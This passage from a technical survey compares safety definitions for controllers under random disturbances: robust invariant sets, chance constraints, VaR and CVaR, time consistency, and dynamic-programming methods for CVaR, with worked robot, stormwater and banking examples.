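Very large values of the penalty n work less well in practice than in theory. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns on the double pendulum, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Removing z from the state made the policy too cautious on this task. Because it had no information about the remaining budget, it left some unused.

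Because the budget is part of the state, an operator can change it after training. When tested with budgets of 40 and 80, policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets. The method does not prevent overruns during training, and every additional constraint adds a variable to the state.

### What the guarantee costs

An invariance guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the gusts reach 0.35 instead of 0.3, the largest robust set shrinks from 3.5 to 3.25. A robot whose filter still uses 3.5 can then start at the edge of that set and leave the allowed set 11 steps later. An error in the dynamics matters even more. If the tilt grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, the bound falls from 3.5 to 2.8, so a 4% error in one coefficient removes a fifth of the set. Methods that learn from experience don't need an explicit model, but without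 one there is no proof that the state will stay in the set.

Computation is the second obstacle. The grid method becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables. Rungger and Tabuada avoid a grid by working with sets made of flat-sided pieces, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Using a barrier function takes little computation, but Massiani and colleagues point out that finding a valid one can be as hard as solving the original control problem.

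Finally, the set may be too small for useful work. If the balancing robot has to lean to 4.5 degrees to reach a shelf, the filter blocks the move, even if the three strong gusts in a row that could then push it past 5 degrees almost never occur. The guarantee ignores how likely each disturbance is, and in Bertsekas's formulation the smallest violation counts as much as the largest. Stronger gusts shrink the set further, and above a strength of about 0.83 it vanishes, because no interval is both wide enough to absorb a gust and narrow enough for the motor to hold. To reduce this conservatism, *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) requires the state to stay in the set only with a stated probability, which also allows for unbounded disturbances.

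## Whether the size of a failure should count

When policy B's robot falls down the stairs, it suffers ten times as much damage as policy A's robot does when it bumps into furniture. The definitions of safety differ in how much weight they give to this difference. The table compares A, which loses 10 in 10% of runs, with B, which loses 100 in 1% of runs, and with two variants of B, one with a failure a hundred times worse and one with a failure a hundred times rarer. The last row assumes that any loss means the robot has left the set it must stay in.

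| | A | B | B with a loss of 10,000 | B failing in 0.01% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Certain to stay in the set | No | No | No | No |

Either change to B makes its average loss differ from A's. VaR stays at zero for all three versions of B, while both changes alter CVaR. CVaR is lower for A than for the original B, although their average losses are equal, because the worst 5% of runs include all of B's failures but only half of A's.

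Both policies fail under positive invariance, whatever the size or frequency of the loss. But the designer can account for severity when choosing the safe set. If the set includes states where the robot bumps into furniture but excludes those where it falls, policy A passes and policy B fails.

### A catastrophe beyond the cutoff

Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the danger of VaR with a more extreme pair of plans. Three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. In these outcomes, a steady plan gives losses of 1, 2 and 3, while a gamble gives losses of 1, 1.99 and 10¹⁰ (ten billion).

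At a tail level of 30%, the steady plan has a VaR of 2, because its cost exceeds 2 with probability 20% but exceeds any lower value with probability at least 60%. The gamble likewise has a VaR of 1.99. A planner that minimises VaR therefore accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to lower the cost of the middle outcome by 0.01. A planner that minimises CVaR at the same level chooses the steady plan, because its CVaR is 2.67 and the gamble's is about 6.7 billion. Even minimising the average cost leads to the steady plan, since the average is 1.8 for that plan and two billion for the gamble.

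Few engineers would choose a tail level of 30%, and at any level below 20% the gamble's VaR is ten billion. But even at a stricter level, VaR doesn't reflect the size of losses that occur less often than that level. At 1%, a plan that loses ten billion in 0.9% of cases can still have a low VaR.

### Adding up separate hazards

VaR is also unreliable when engineers assess hazards one at a time. This happened with the fleet of six independent robots following policy B, and it can happen within a single machine. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 if it falls down the stairs and another 100 if it drives into a glass door. The two accidents are independent, and each has a probability of 4%.

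Each hazard on its own has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level. But at least one accident happens with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of the total loss is 100. Two teams could each certify one hazard against a VaR limit of 0 and still deliver a robot that violates that limit.

The CVaR of each hazard is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80, and the CVaR of the total is about 103. Adding the separate figures gives 160. Because CVaR is subadditive, this sum never understates the CVaR of the total.

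A designer who prefers to work with probabilities can avoid the problem by dividing the tail level between the accidents. If each has a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability that either occurs is at most 5%, by Boole's inequality. The favourable CVaR of 103 also depends on the accidents being independent. If the same wet floor causes both, the robot loses 200 in 4% of runs and the CVaR is 160.

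### When the dispute disappears

All these examples contain large losses that are rare enough to fall beyond the cutoff. If losses follow a normal distribution, limiting VaR has nearly the same effect as limiting CVaR at a suitably chosen tail level, because both measures are the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 2.326 for VaR at 1% and 2.338 for CVaR at 2.5%. The CVaR multiple is the height of the standard normal curve at its 2.5% cutoff divided by the tail level, or 0.05845/0.025.

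If losses are normally distributed, a limit on CVaR at 2.5% is the same constraint as a limit on VaR at 0.97%. VaR is not subadditive in general, but it is if the losses are jointly normal and the tail level is below 50%. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so the VaR of the total is never more than the sum of the separate VaRs.

The gap between the two measures widens when the tail is heavier than a normal distribution's. The table compares policy B with a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and with a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails.

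| Distribution of the loss | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 9.95 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| Pareto, P(L > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Policy B | 0 | 40 |

If losses are normally distributed, the frequency of large losses determines their size, so a measure that ignores size loses no information. This doesn't hold for policy B, because how often it falls doesn't indicate how much damage a fall does.

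### The change in bank regulation

Bank regulators also faced this choice. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international forum of supervisors, sets standards for the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. Under its 1996 rules, banks could use VaR from their own models to calculate the capital for their trading activities. The cutoff was 99%, or α = 1% in the convention used here.

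The losses of the 2007–09 financial crisis showed that the capital required of banks under VaR was too low. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR requirement, calculated for stressed market conditions. The Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that this was not enough because both calculations ignored losses with a probability below 1%. This gave banks "perverse incentives" to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose a great deal in rare ones.

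A hypothetical trade shows the incentive. A trader collects 1 for insuring someone against an event with a probability of 0.9%, and pays out 1,000 if it happens. The trade loses 8 on average, but its VaR at 1% is −1, which looks like a profit. Its CVaR at 2.5% is 359.

In May 2012, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the name for CVaR in banking. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) settled on a level of 97.5%, or α = 2.5%, and argued that expected shortfall accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the cutoff. The change became part of the final standard in January 2016. Since the two measures nearly coincide for normally distributed losses, the switch by itself would hardly affect a bank with such losses, but it raises the capital requirement for a bank with a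 heavy tail.

Besides introducing the new measure, the Basel Committee's 2013 proposals limited how much credit a bank could take for diversification. Banks had reduced their capital requirements by assuming, based on correlations from before the crisis, that gains in one market would offset losses in another. According to the Committee, this benefit disappeared in the crisis, just as the benefit of independence disappears for the robot on a wet floor.

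However, expected shortfall is harder to compare with actual losses than VaR is. Carver reports in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that regulators considered it sufficient to go on testing VaR, although this leaves out the tail losses that had motivated the switch to expected shortfall.

The argument about incentives applies to learned policies too. Like a trader, a training algorithm searches for whatever improves performance within the limit. If a robot can save time by taking the stairs faster, and this makes falls worse but no more frequent, a chance constraint does not penalize the extra speed.

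### Failures without a price

Banks measure every loss in money, and Majumdar and Pavone assume that robots' losses can be measured the same way when they imagine deposits for robots. They also accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. Their case against VaR is therefore about losses that vary in size and have a meaningful price.

VaR needs much less information than CVaR, because a designer only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. If f is a strictly increasing function, the loss L exceeds η exactly when f(L) exceeds f(η), so rescaling the losses cannot change which of two policies has the lower VaR. CVaR averages the losses, so it also depends on how far apart they are.

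Suppose a company records accidents by severity class instead of cost, with 0 for no accident, 1 for a bump and 2 for a fall. At the 5% level, policy A now has a VaR of 1 and a CVaR of 1. Policy B has a VaR of 0, as before, and a CVaR of 0.01 × 2/0.05 = 0.4. B is now safer by CVaR as well as by VaR, although the robots' behavior has not changed.

CVaR at 5% favours A only if a fall costs more than five times as much as a bump. If a fall only damages the robot, the designer can compare repair bills, but if the robot may fall on a child, there is no agreed price for the injury and the result depends on the number the designer chooses. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting a cost function until an average reflects risk can turn into "cost function hacking". The same objection applies to adjusting the price of an injury until the CVaR looks reasonable.

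For yes-or-no failures, a CVaR limit is just a stricter chance constraint, and the arbitrary size assigned to the failure determines how often it may happen. If only an irreversible failure matters, such as the loss of a rover, a limit of 50 on the CVaR at 5% allows a failure probability of 2.5 in a million when the designer sets the size of the loss at a million, and 2.5 in a billion when the designer sets it at a billion. If the designer cannot justify the size, the resulting probability is also unjustified, and the designer may as well choose the probability directly.

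This is a good argument for ignoring differences among catastrophes, but not for treating a bump like a fall. A designer can use several chance constraints to distinguish a bump from a fall without deciding how much worse a fall is. For example, the loss may exceed 5 in at most 10% of runs and exceed 50 in at most 0.1%. Policy A meets both limits, but Policy B breaks the second because its loss exceeds 50 in 1% of runs. These constraints still ignore differences in size above 50, so the highest threshold should be set where all larger losses are equally unacceptable.

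### Risk-sensitive safe sets

When a failure consists of leaving an allowed set, the distance from that set can measure its size without a price. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use this to combine CVaR with sets of states. Let g(x) be the extent to which state x violates the limits, for instance the number of degrees by which a robot's tilt exceeds 5. The loss G of a run is the largest violation at any step:

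G = max { g(x₀), g(x₁), …, g(x_N) }

The risk-sensitive safe set for a tail level α and a tolerance r contains every starting state from which some policy can keep the CVaR of G within r:

S(α, r) = { x₀ : the lowest achievable CVaR(α) of G is at most r }

The balancing robot shows how a risk-sensitive safe set differs from a robust one. Suppose each gust has a strength of 0.3 and is equally likely to push to either side. From a tilt of 4 degrees, a robot that uses full effort when necessary exceeds 5 degrees within seven steps only if all seven gusts push outwards. This has a probability of 1/128, or 0.78%, and the excess is 0.29 degrees. The CVaR of G at 5% is therefore 0.0078 × 0.29/0.05, or about 0.05 degrees. With a tolerance of 0.1 degrees, the tilt of 4 degrees is in the risk-sensitive safe set for these seven steps, although it is outside the robust set. If the same 0.78% of runs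 exceeded the limit by 30 degrees, the CVaR would be 4.7 degrees and the tilt would be outside the risk-sensitive set too.

The definition includes the chance constraint as a special case. Let g be 1 outside the allowed set and 0 inside, so that G is 1 if the run is ever unsafe and 0 otherwise. At α = 100%, the CVaR of G is its average, which is the probability that the run is ever unsafe. With r = ε, the set contains the states from which some policy keeps this probability at or below ε. Control theorists call this set a probabilistic safe set.

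*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Samuelson and Yang, 2018) limits the CVaR of the state's distance from the allowed set at each step instead of over the whole run. With a tolerance of zero, the state must stay in the allowed set with probability one, whatever the tail level α. With a tolerance δ above zero, the state is within δ of the allowed set after each step with probability at least 1 − α, given the run so far. The guaranteed probability of staying within δ for all T steps is therefore (1 − α)ᵀ, which is only 48% for seven steps at α = 10%. In the paper's example of a warehouse that reorders stock, a smaller tolerance raised the expected cost and left fewer starting stock levels from which the constraint could be met.

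### Computing the sets

The exact risk-sensitive safe set is hard to compute because it involves both a CVaR and a maximum over the run. Chapman and colleagues therefore use an upper bound with an adjustable constant m ≥ 1:

CVaR(α) of G ≤ (1/m) · log( (1/α) · E[ Σₜ exp(m · g(xₜ)) ] )

The exponentials make the largest violation dominate the sum, and the logarithm converts the result back to the original units. The factor 1/α appears because the CVaR of a non-negative quantity is at most its average divided by α. The remaining term is the expectation of a sum over steps, which a planner can minimise with the Bellman equation. Since α only divides the result, the same calculation can be used for every tail level. Any starting state whose bound is at most r belongs to the risk-sensitive safe set.

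An earlier version, *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019), kept the CVaR in the calculation and added the tail level to the state. The calculation took about 230 hours on a four-core machine for two stormwater tanks and 48 steps.

One numerical example in the 2021 paper is a cooling system that should keep a temperature between 20 and 21 °C for an hour. It adjusts the cooling every five minutes, and random disturbances change the temperature by up to 0.5 degrees either way. The model's parameters imply that no robust control invariant set exists within this range. The disturbances span one degree, so the controller would have to aim for exactly 20.5 at every step. But from 21 degrees, full cooling only lowers the temperature to 20.8, and the next disturbance can raise it to 21.3. Requiring robust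 invariance would therefore rule out every starting temperature. The risk-sensitive sets instead grade starting temperatures by how far the system is likely to stray in its worst runs.

The other example again uses two stormwater tanks, over two hours of a storm. They hold 3.5 and 5 feet of water, and an automated valve controls the flow between them. The violation g is the number of feet by which the water exceeds a tank's capacity, taking the larger value of the two tanks. Chapman and colleagues computed the starting water levels that the bound certifies, and used simulation to estimate the full set of levels from which the same policy meets the tolerance. The table gives the share of that estimated set that the bound certified.

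| Tolerance r | α = 99% | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 feet | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 72.5% |
| 1 foot | 82.9% | 84.2% | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| 1.5 feet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 66.0% |

The bound thus covers between two thirds and five sixths of the starting levels that are acceptable under this policy. A better policy might make more levels acceptable, so the bound could cover a smaller share of the true risk-sensitive safe set.

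The bound also cannot certify very small tolerances. If the tanks never overflow, every exponential equals 1 and the sum over the 25 time points is 25. With Chapman and colleagues' value of m = 22, the bound is still 0.28 feet at α = 5% and 0.46 feet at α = 0.1%, so an engineer who wants to show that the tanks will almost never overflow needs a different method.

Using distance also leaves some arbitrary choices. The stormwater example treats a foot of overflow at one tank as equal to a foot at the other, even if one tank is in a field and the other is next to a basement. A foot of water may also do far more than twice the damage of half a foot. For the walking humanoid, the designer would have to decide how many radians of roll are as bad as a centimetre of lost height.

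## Whether a risk limit set at the start stays valid during the run

A system that meets a risk limit at the start of a run can fail to meet it later. For example, the balancing robot starts at a tilt of 4 degrees with seven steps to go, and the CVaR of its largest violation at α = 5% must not exceed 0.1 degrees. At the start this CVaR is about 0.05 degrees, so the robot meets the limit. In a quarter of runs, the first two gusts both push outwards and the tilt reaches 4.22 degrees. The robot then exceeds 5 degrees if the other five gusts also push outwards, which has a probability of 1/32. The CVaR over the remaining steps is 0.031 × 0.29/0.05, or about 0.18 degrees, so the robot no longer meets the limit.

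Any average or probability changes after a bad outcome, so a change in the risk figure during the run is not a fault in itself. The expected cost at the start is always the probability-weighted average of the expected costs calculated later. With VaR and CVaR, the later values may not determine the starting value, and then a planner cannot work backwards from the horizon in the usual way.

### The tower property

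The Bellman equation for expected cost rests on what mathematicians call the tower property:

E[L] = E[ E[L | s₁] ]

The expected loss at the start is the average of the expected losses from the states that may come next. Suppose policy B's robot reaches the top of the stairs in 10% of runs and falls in 10% of those, so it still loses 100 in 1% of all runs. The table shows what happens when a planner tries to calculate the figure at the start from only the figures for the later states.

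| | At the top of the stairs | Anywhere else | Average of the later figures | Same measure applied to the later figures | Correct figure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at 5% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

According to Petrik, the worst case and the entropic risk measure, (1/β) · log E[exp(βL)] with β > 0, have the tower property, as the average loss does. The entropic risk measure has it because the exponential of a sum is a product, which a planner can break down step by step. But this measure is not positively homogeneous, so the same β represents a different attitude to risk when the designer switches from dollars to cents. Petrik considers it often impractical for this reason.

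### When judgements contradict each other

A way of measuring risk is time-consistent if a plan that it ranks as less risky in every situation that can arise later also ranks as less risky now. (The two plans must have the same costs up to that later point.) Majumdar and Pavone show with a scenario tree, a diagram of all the ways a run can unfold, that CVaR lacks this property. The tail level is two thirds, and a plan is acceptable if its CVaR is at most 0. There is only one policy, so nobody has any choices to make. The following losses, where a negative loss is a gain, produce the situation they describe:

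| Where the designer assesses the plan | Equally likely losses | CVaR at α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First possible state after one step | 10, −12, −14 | (10 − 12)/2 = −1 |
| Second possible state after one step | 20, −22, −22 | (20 − 22)/2 = −1 |
| Start | all six | (20 + 10 − 12 − 14)/4 = 1 |

The plan is unacceptable at the start, although it will be acceptable after one step whatever happens. This is because the worst four of the six outcomes include all three from the first state but only one from the second. The initial assessment therefore uses a tail level of 100% in the first state and one third in the second, while the later assessments use two thirds in both.

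Other risk measures can fail in the opposite and more dangerous direction. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example that amounts to two tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. The loss is 100 if the tosses differ, and the risk is the higher of the two possible expected losses. Before the first toss, the risk is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48. After it, the risk is 60, whichever way the coin fell. The plan therefore meets a limit of 50 at the start but exceeds it after the first toss.

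CVaR cannot fail in this way. Its value at the start is never below the average of its later values, so if every later value exceeds the limit, the first one does too. This agrees with the classification in *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016), which distinguishes several weaker forms of consistency. According to the survey, VaR is more consistent than CVaR in judging whether a plan is acceptable. If the probability that the loss exceeds c is at most 5% from every possible next state, it is also at most 5% from the start, because the starting probability is an average of the later ones. A chance constraint therefore can't produce the contradiction in the scenario tree.

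But VaR can still reverse its ranking of two plans when new information arrives. Suppose it rains in half of all runs. On the first route, a robot loses 100 in half of the rainy runs and nothing otherwise. On the second, it loses 101 in 6% of the rainy runs and nothing in the other rainy runs, and it always loses 1 in dry weather. At α = 5%, before the weather is known, the first route has a VaR of 100 and the second has a VaR of 1. Once the weather is known, the second route has the higher VaR whether it rains (101 against 100) or stays dry (1 against 0).

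Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, list irrational behaviours that can result when a controller assesses risk inconsistently over time. The controller may deliberately seek losses, treat a state as dangerous although it is favourable under every disturbance, or accept a problem as solvable although no later course of events meets the limit. They think designers should require automatic controllers to be consistent, even if people aren't always.

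### Keeping to the original plan

Samuelson and Yang describe two responses to the inconsistency. One is to accept it, by committing to the plan that is best as seen from the start and never revising it. The other is to choose a risk measure that is consistent. Commitment is reasonable if the limit is a promise about a whole fleet. An operator who promises that the worst 5% of runs will lose at most 20 on average has not promised a specific limit for the robot at the top of the stairs. Commitment is less reasonable if someone at the bottom of the stairs wants to know how safe the robot is now.

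Commitment also matters for limits on average cost, even though averages have the tower property. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) considers whether the remainder of an optimal plan is still optimal for the remaining problem. It may not be if the designer imposes the same numerical limit again at every step. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) adapts an example by Haviv in which someone enters a lottery and then decides whether to squander or save money. With a limit of 0.3 on the expected constraint cost, the best plan before the draw is to squander after a win and save after a loss. If the limit is again 0.3 after the draw, the best choice is to save in both cases. The original plan can exceed 0.3 after a win because it stays below 0.3 after a loss, but a fresh limit rules this out. Solving a Bellman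 equation in which the threshold changes along the way gives a plan that remains optimal.

### Nesting one-step risk measures

Andrzej Ruszczyński (2010) restored the Bellman equation by measuring risk one step at a time. The planner computes

V(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + CVaR(α) of V(s′) }

backwards from the horizon. The risk of the whole run is then a CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR, with one layer for each step. Any nesting of coherent one-step measures is time-consistent, and Chow and Pavone report that, under weak assumptions, there are no other time-consistent measures. Singh and colleagues use such measures for linear systems with random disturbances. Their controller solves a convex optimisation problem at every step, which is fast enough for real-time use if the horizon is moderate.

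The drawback is that the resulting number has no simple meaning. For the robot that can fall only after reaching the stairs, the nested CVaR at 5% is 100, as the table for policy B shows. If a single random event with a probability of 1% decides whether the robot falls, the nested CVaR is 20. If the same 1% is spread evenly over 500 steps, it is about 18. The robot loses 100 in 1% of runs in all three cases, so the ordinary CVaR is 20 each time. Because the nested CVaR differs between them, it violates law invariance, one of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms.

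As the figure of 18 shows, nesting is not always conservative. *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control* (2019) compares nested limits with limits that apply CVaR separately to the cost of each stage, and notes that neither implies the other. In its example, a loss of 100 occurs only if an event with a probability of 20% happens four times in a row. At a tail level of 80%, the CVaR is 0.2 and the nested CVaR is 0.39. CVaR divides the probability of the loss by 0.8 once, which raises it from 0.0016 to 0.002. Nested CVaR divides by 0.8 at every stage, so each 0.2 becomes 0.25 and the product is 0.0039.

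Nested-CVaR policies can also perform poorly in practice. Petrik compares methods for entropic value-at-risk, a stricter relative of CVaR, on five test problems. The nested-CVaR policies scored below the risk-neutral ones on all five, and policies trained for ordinary CVaR did so on three. Majumdar and Pavone nevertheless recommend nesting for multi-step decisions. They acknowledge that nested risk is harder to interpret than the risk of a total cost, and leave open whether a risk measure can be both consistent and clear in meaning.

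### Adding the accumulated loss to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) kept the CVaR of the total loss and enlarged the state instead. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which an operator sets aside a reserve z and pays 1/α times any loss beyond it. For a fixed reserve, the policy only has to minimise the average uncovered loss, E[max(L − z, 0)]. The planner can do this with the Bellman equation if the state includes what is left of the reserve. After a step with cost c, this is

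z′ = (z − c)/γ

which is the same rule as for a remaining budget. At the horizon, the system pays whatever the reserve did not cover. A separate search finds the starting reserve that minimises z plus 1/α times this payment.

The method is exact, and it shows how an optimal CVaR policy behaves during a run. As long as the remaining reserve exceeds anything the system could still lose, further losses do not affect the objective. Once the reserve is gone, every further loss counts in full and the policy minimises the average further loss. A robot may therefore be careless early on, very cautious when the reserve is nearly used up, and risk-neutral after a large loss. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes the same adjustment in terms of the tail level. In its two-stage example, the level must rise from 10% in the first state to 100% in the second for the later decision to fit the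 original plan. A planner who keeps it at 10% prefers one policy in the first state and a different one in the second.

A policy that depends only on the ordinary state cannot make this adjustment. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that most methods that train with CVaR gradients still search only among such policies.

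Computation is a larger problem. The remaining reserve becomes part of the state and can take any value in a range, so even a small grid of states becomes continuous. Dividing the reserve into 1,000 levels multiplies the number of states by 1,000.

### Adding the tail level to the state

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed to track the tail level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They used a formula by Pflug and Pichler that corrects the mismatch in the scenario tree. If p(s) is the probability that the run enters state s next, then

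CVaR(α) of L = max over w of Σₛ w(s) · CVaR(α · w(s)/p(s)) of L from s

The weight w(s) is the share of the tail made up of runs through s. The weights sum to one, and none may exceed p(s)/α. We can again imagine an adversary who chooses the weights to make the result as bad as possible.

In the scenario tree, the adversary puts three quarters of the tail in the first state and one quarter in the second. This gives tail levels of 100% and one third, as before. The CVaR at these levels is −16/3 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the weighted sum is ¾ × (−16/3) + ¼ × 20 = 1, which is the correct value at the start.

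Chow, Tamar and colleagues turned this into a planning method by choosing the best action for each combination of state and tail level. Several later papers adopted it. The only approximation seemed to be the grid of tail levels, which could be as fine as necessary.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is wrong. Their counterexample has a single decision. A run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the policy can either play safe and lose nothing, or gamble, with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. In the second state, the run gains 10. The tail level is 50%.

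If the policy takes the safe action, every run in the worst half loses 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that gain 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. Randomising between the two actions does not bring the CVaR below 0, so the correct answer is 0.

Now apply the formula. Let w be the share of the tail in the first state, which is also the tail level there, because α and both starting probabilities are 0.5. The weighted sums are

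- for the safe policy: 10w − 10
- for the gamble: the smaller of 60w − 10 and 50 − 90w

| Share w | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | −10 | 2 | 14 | −4 | −22 | −40 | 14 |
| Lower of the two | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −22 | −40 | −4 |

For each policy on its own, the highest value over w is the correct CVaR. The recursion instead picks the better action at each tail level, which gives the bottom row, and only then takes the highest value. It returns −4, equivalent to a reward of 4, although no policy achieves anything better than 0. In symbols,

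min over policies of (max over w) = 0, but max over w of (min over policies) = −4

The recursion has exchanged the minimum and the maximum, so the policy's action can depend on the adversary's choice of w. The policy can play safe when w is below 0.6 and gamble when w is above. A real policy has to choose one action in the first state. If it plays safe, the adversary moves the whole tail to that state and the result is 0.

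A finer grid does not remove the error, because the value −4 occurs exactly at w = 0.6 and a finer grid only locates that point more precisely. The recursion is also an unreliable way to choose an action. The two actions tie at w = 0.6, so it could just as well return the gamble, whose CVaR is 14.

The result contradicts two theorems in the 2015 paper and the claim that several methods built on it are optimal. Hau and colleagues mention motion planning for automated vehicles among the applications. The result also affects the early calculation by Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues for two stormwater tanks, because that calculation included the tail level in its state. It does not affect methods that track the accumulated loss.

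The decomposition remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy, because with only one policy there is no minimum to exchange with the maximum. The first two rows of the table give the correct values. Hau and colleagues suggest that others missed the error because the method works in this case.

### Why the tail level works for VaR

For VaR, the same kind of state gives an exact planning method. Meeting the chance constraint P(L > c) ≤ α means dividing an allowance among the states. If runs from state s may exceed c with probability ζ(s), the constraint holds as long as Σ p(s) · ζ(s) ≤ α. Hau and colleagues prove that

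VaR(α) of L = min over ζ of the largest VaR(ζ(s)) of L from any state s

where ζ ranges over all divisions that respect the allowance. The designer, who wants the loss to be low, chooses ζ. For CVaR an adversary chooses the weights. Choosing a policy and dividing an allowance are both minimisations, and the order of two minimisations doesn't matter.

In the counterexample with α = 25%, the planner can give the first state an allowance of 40% and the second state none, which uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% in total. At an allowance of 40%, the gamble in the first state has a VaR of −100. The second state always gives −10, so the VaR of the whole run is −10, whereas playing safe would give 0. The policy reaches −10 by taking a one-in-five risk of losing 50, which is within the allowance.

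Petrik considers it an advantage that one calculation covers all tail levels, though the method is conceptually complex. Even with this method, finding the policy with the best VaR is hard in general. Petrik's slides classify the problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on all large instances.

### Feedback at every step

That leaves the accumulated loss as the exact state for CVaR. This state has been awkward for learning because, in Bäuerle and Ott's version, individual steps have no cost and the only feedback is the uncovered loss at the horizon. With an infinite horizon, the Bellman equation contains no costs at all, so a value of zero everywhere also solves it. Excluding this useless solution requires restricting the search to a special class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

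Muni and colleagues remove the difficulty by charging the uncovered loss as it arises. If z is the remaining reserve and c the cost of the step, the new step cost is

max(c − z, 0) − max(−z, 0)

which is the increase in the uncovered amount. Suppose the reserve is 40 and three steps cost 30, 20 and 10, without discounting. The old version charges 0, 0 and 20. The new version charges 0, 10 and 10. The totals are the same, so the best policy is too, but the learner finds out at the second step that the reserve has run out.

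With this change, the correct value function is the only bounded solution of the new Bellman equation. From any bounded starting point, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. The reserve also needs to cover only a limited range, because values beyond the largest possible total loss change nothing.

The reserve is still continuous, so Muni and colleagues round it to a grid. Rounding always down gives a bound on one side of the true optimum and rounding always up gives a bound on the other. If the grid points are Δ apart, each bound is within

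γΔ/((1 − γ) · α)

of the best achievable CVaR. This guarantee can be weak. Suppose steps cost at most 10 and γ = 0.99, so that a run can lose at most 1,000. A grid of 5,000 points over the full range from −1,000 to 1,000 has a spacing of 0.4, and at α = 5% the guaranteed error is about 790.

Their Q-learning algorithm learns from experience without a model. Once it has observed the cost of a step, it can calculate the next reserve for every possible current reserve, so it updates the whole grid at once. Under standard conditions, it converges to the solution on the grid with probability one. One training run is enough for every tail level, because the tail level affects only the choice of starting reserve.

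Muni and colleagues tested a planning version and a learning version on a grid map where a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They trained each version ten times with 5,000 reserve levels and ran each policy 10,000 times. As the tail level decreased, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters. At small tail levels, its CVaR was better than the risk-neutral policy's. The two versions agreed closely except at tail levels between 50% and 60%, where the preferred route changes. The upper and lower bounds moved closer to the true value as the grid became finer. All the tests used small maps with a table of values, and Muni and colleagues leave combining the method with neural networks to future work.

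### Why invariance needs no memory

Positive invariance avoids these difficulties because its condition is the same at every state. The actions allowed to the balancing robot at a tilt of 3 degrees do not depend on how strong the last ten gusts were or how much risk the robot has already taken. The guarantee that held at the start still holds in full after every step, whereas the robot that started at 4 degrees under a CVaR limit lost its guarantee after two gusts.

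Invariance satisfies the tower property because it relies on the worst case, and the worst of several worst cases is the overall worst case. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* notes that the fixed, adjusted and nested versions of CVaR all coincide with the worst case as α shrinks to zero, and with the plain average at α = 100%. One has to choose between consistency and a clear meaning only when α lies between these two extremes.

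The lack of memory also has the disadvantage that a robot can't take more risk later because its run has been calm so far, whereas a policy that tracked its unused risk budget could. To allow this, a designer has to add the memory to the state, as Sauté RL does with its remaining budget.

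## Whether a system can stay safe indefinitely under random disturbances

The balancing robot's robust set, |x| ≤ 3.5, rests on the assumption that no gust is stronger than 0.3. Many engineers instead model disturbances with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Suppose the tilt still follows x′ = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1, but the gusts are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. At x = 3.5, full effort brings the tilt down to 3.2 on average. A gust above 0.3, or three standard deviations, pushes the tilt past 3.5 and out of the set. The probability of such a gust is 0.135% at each step.

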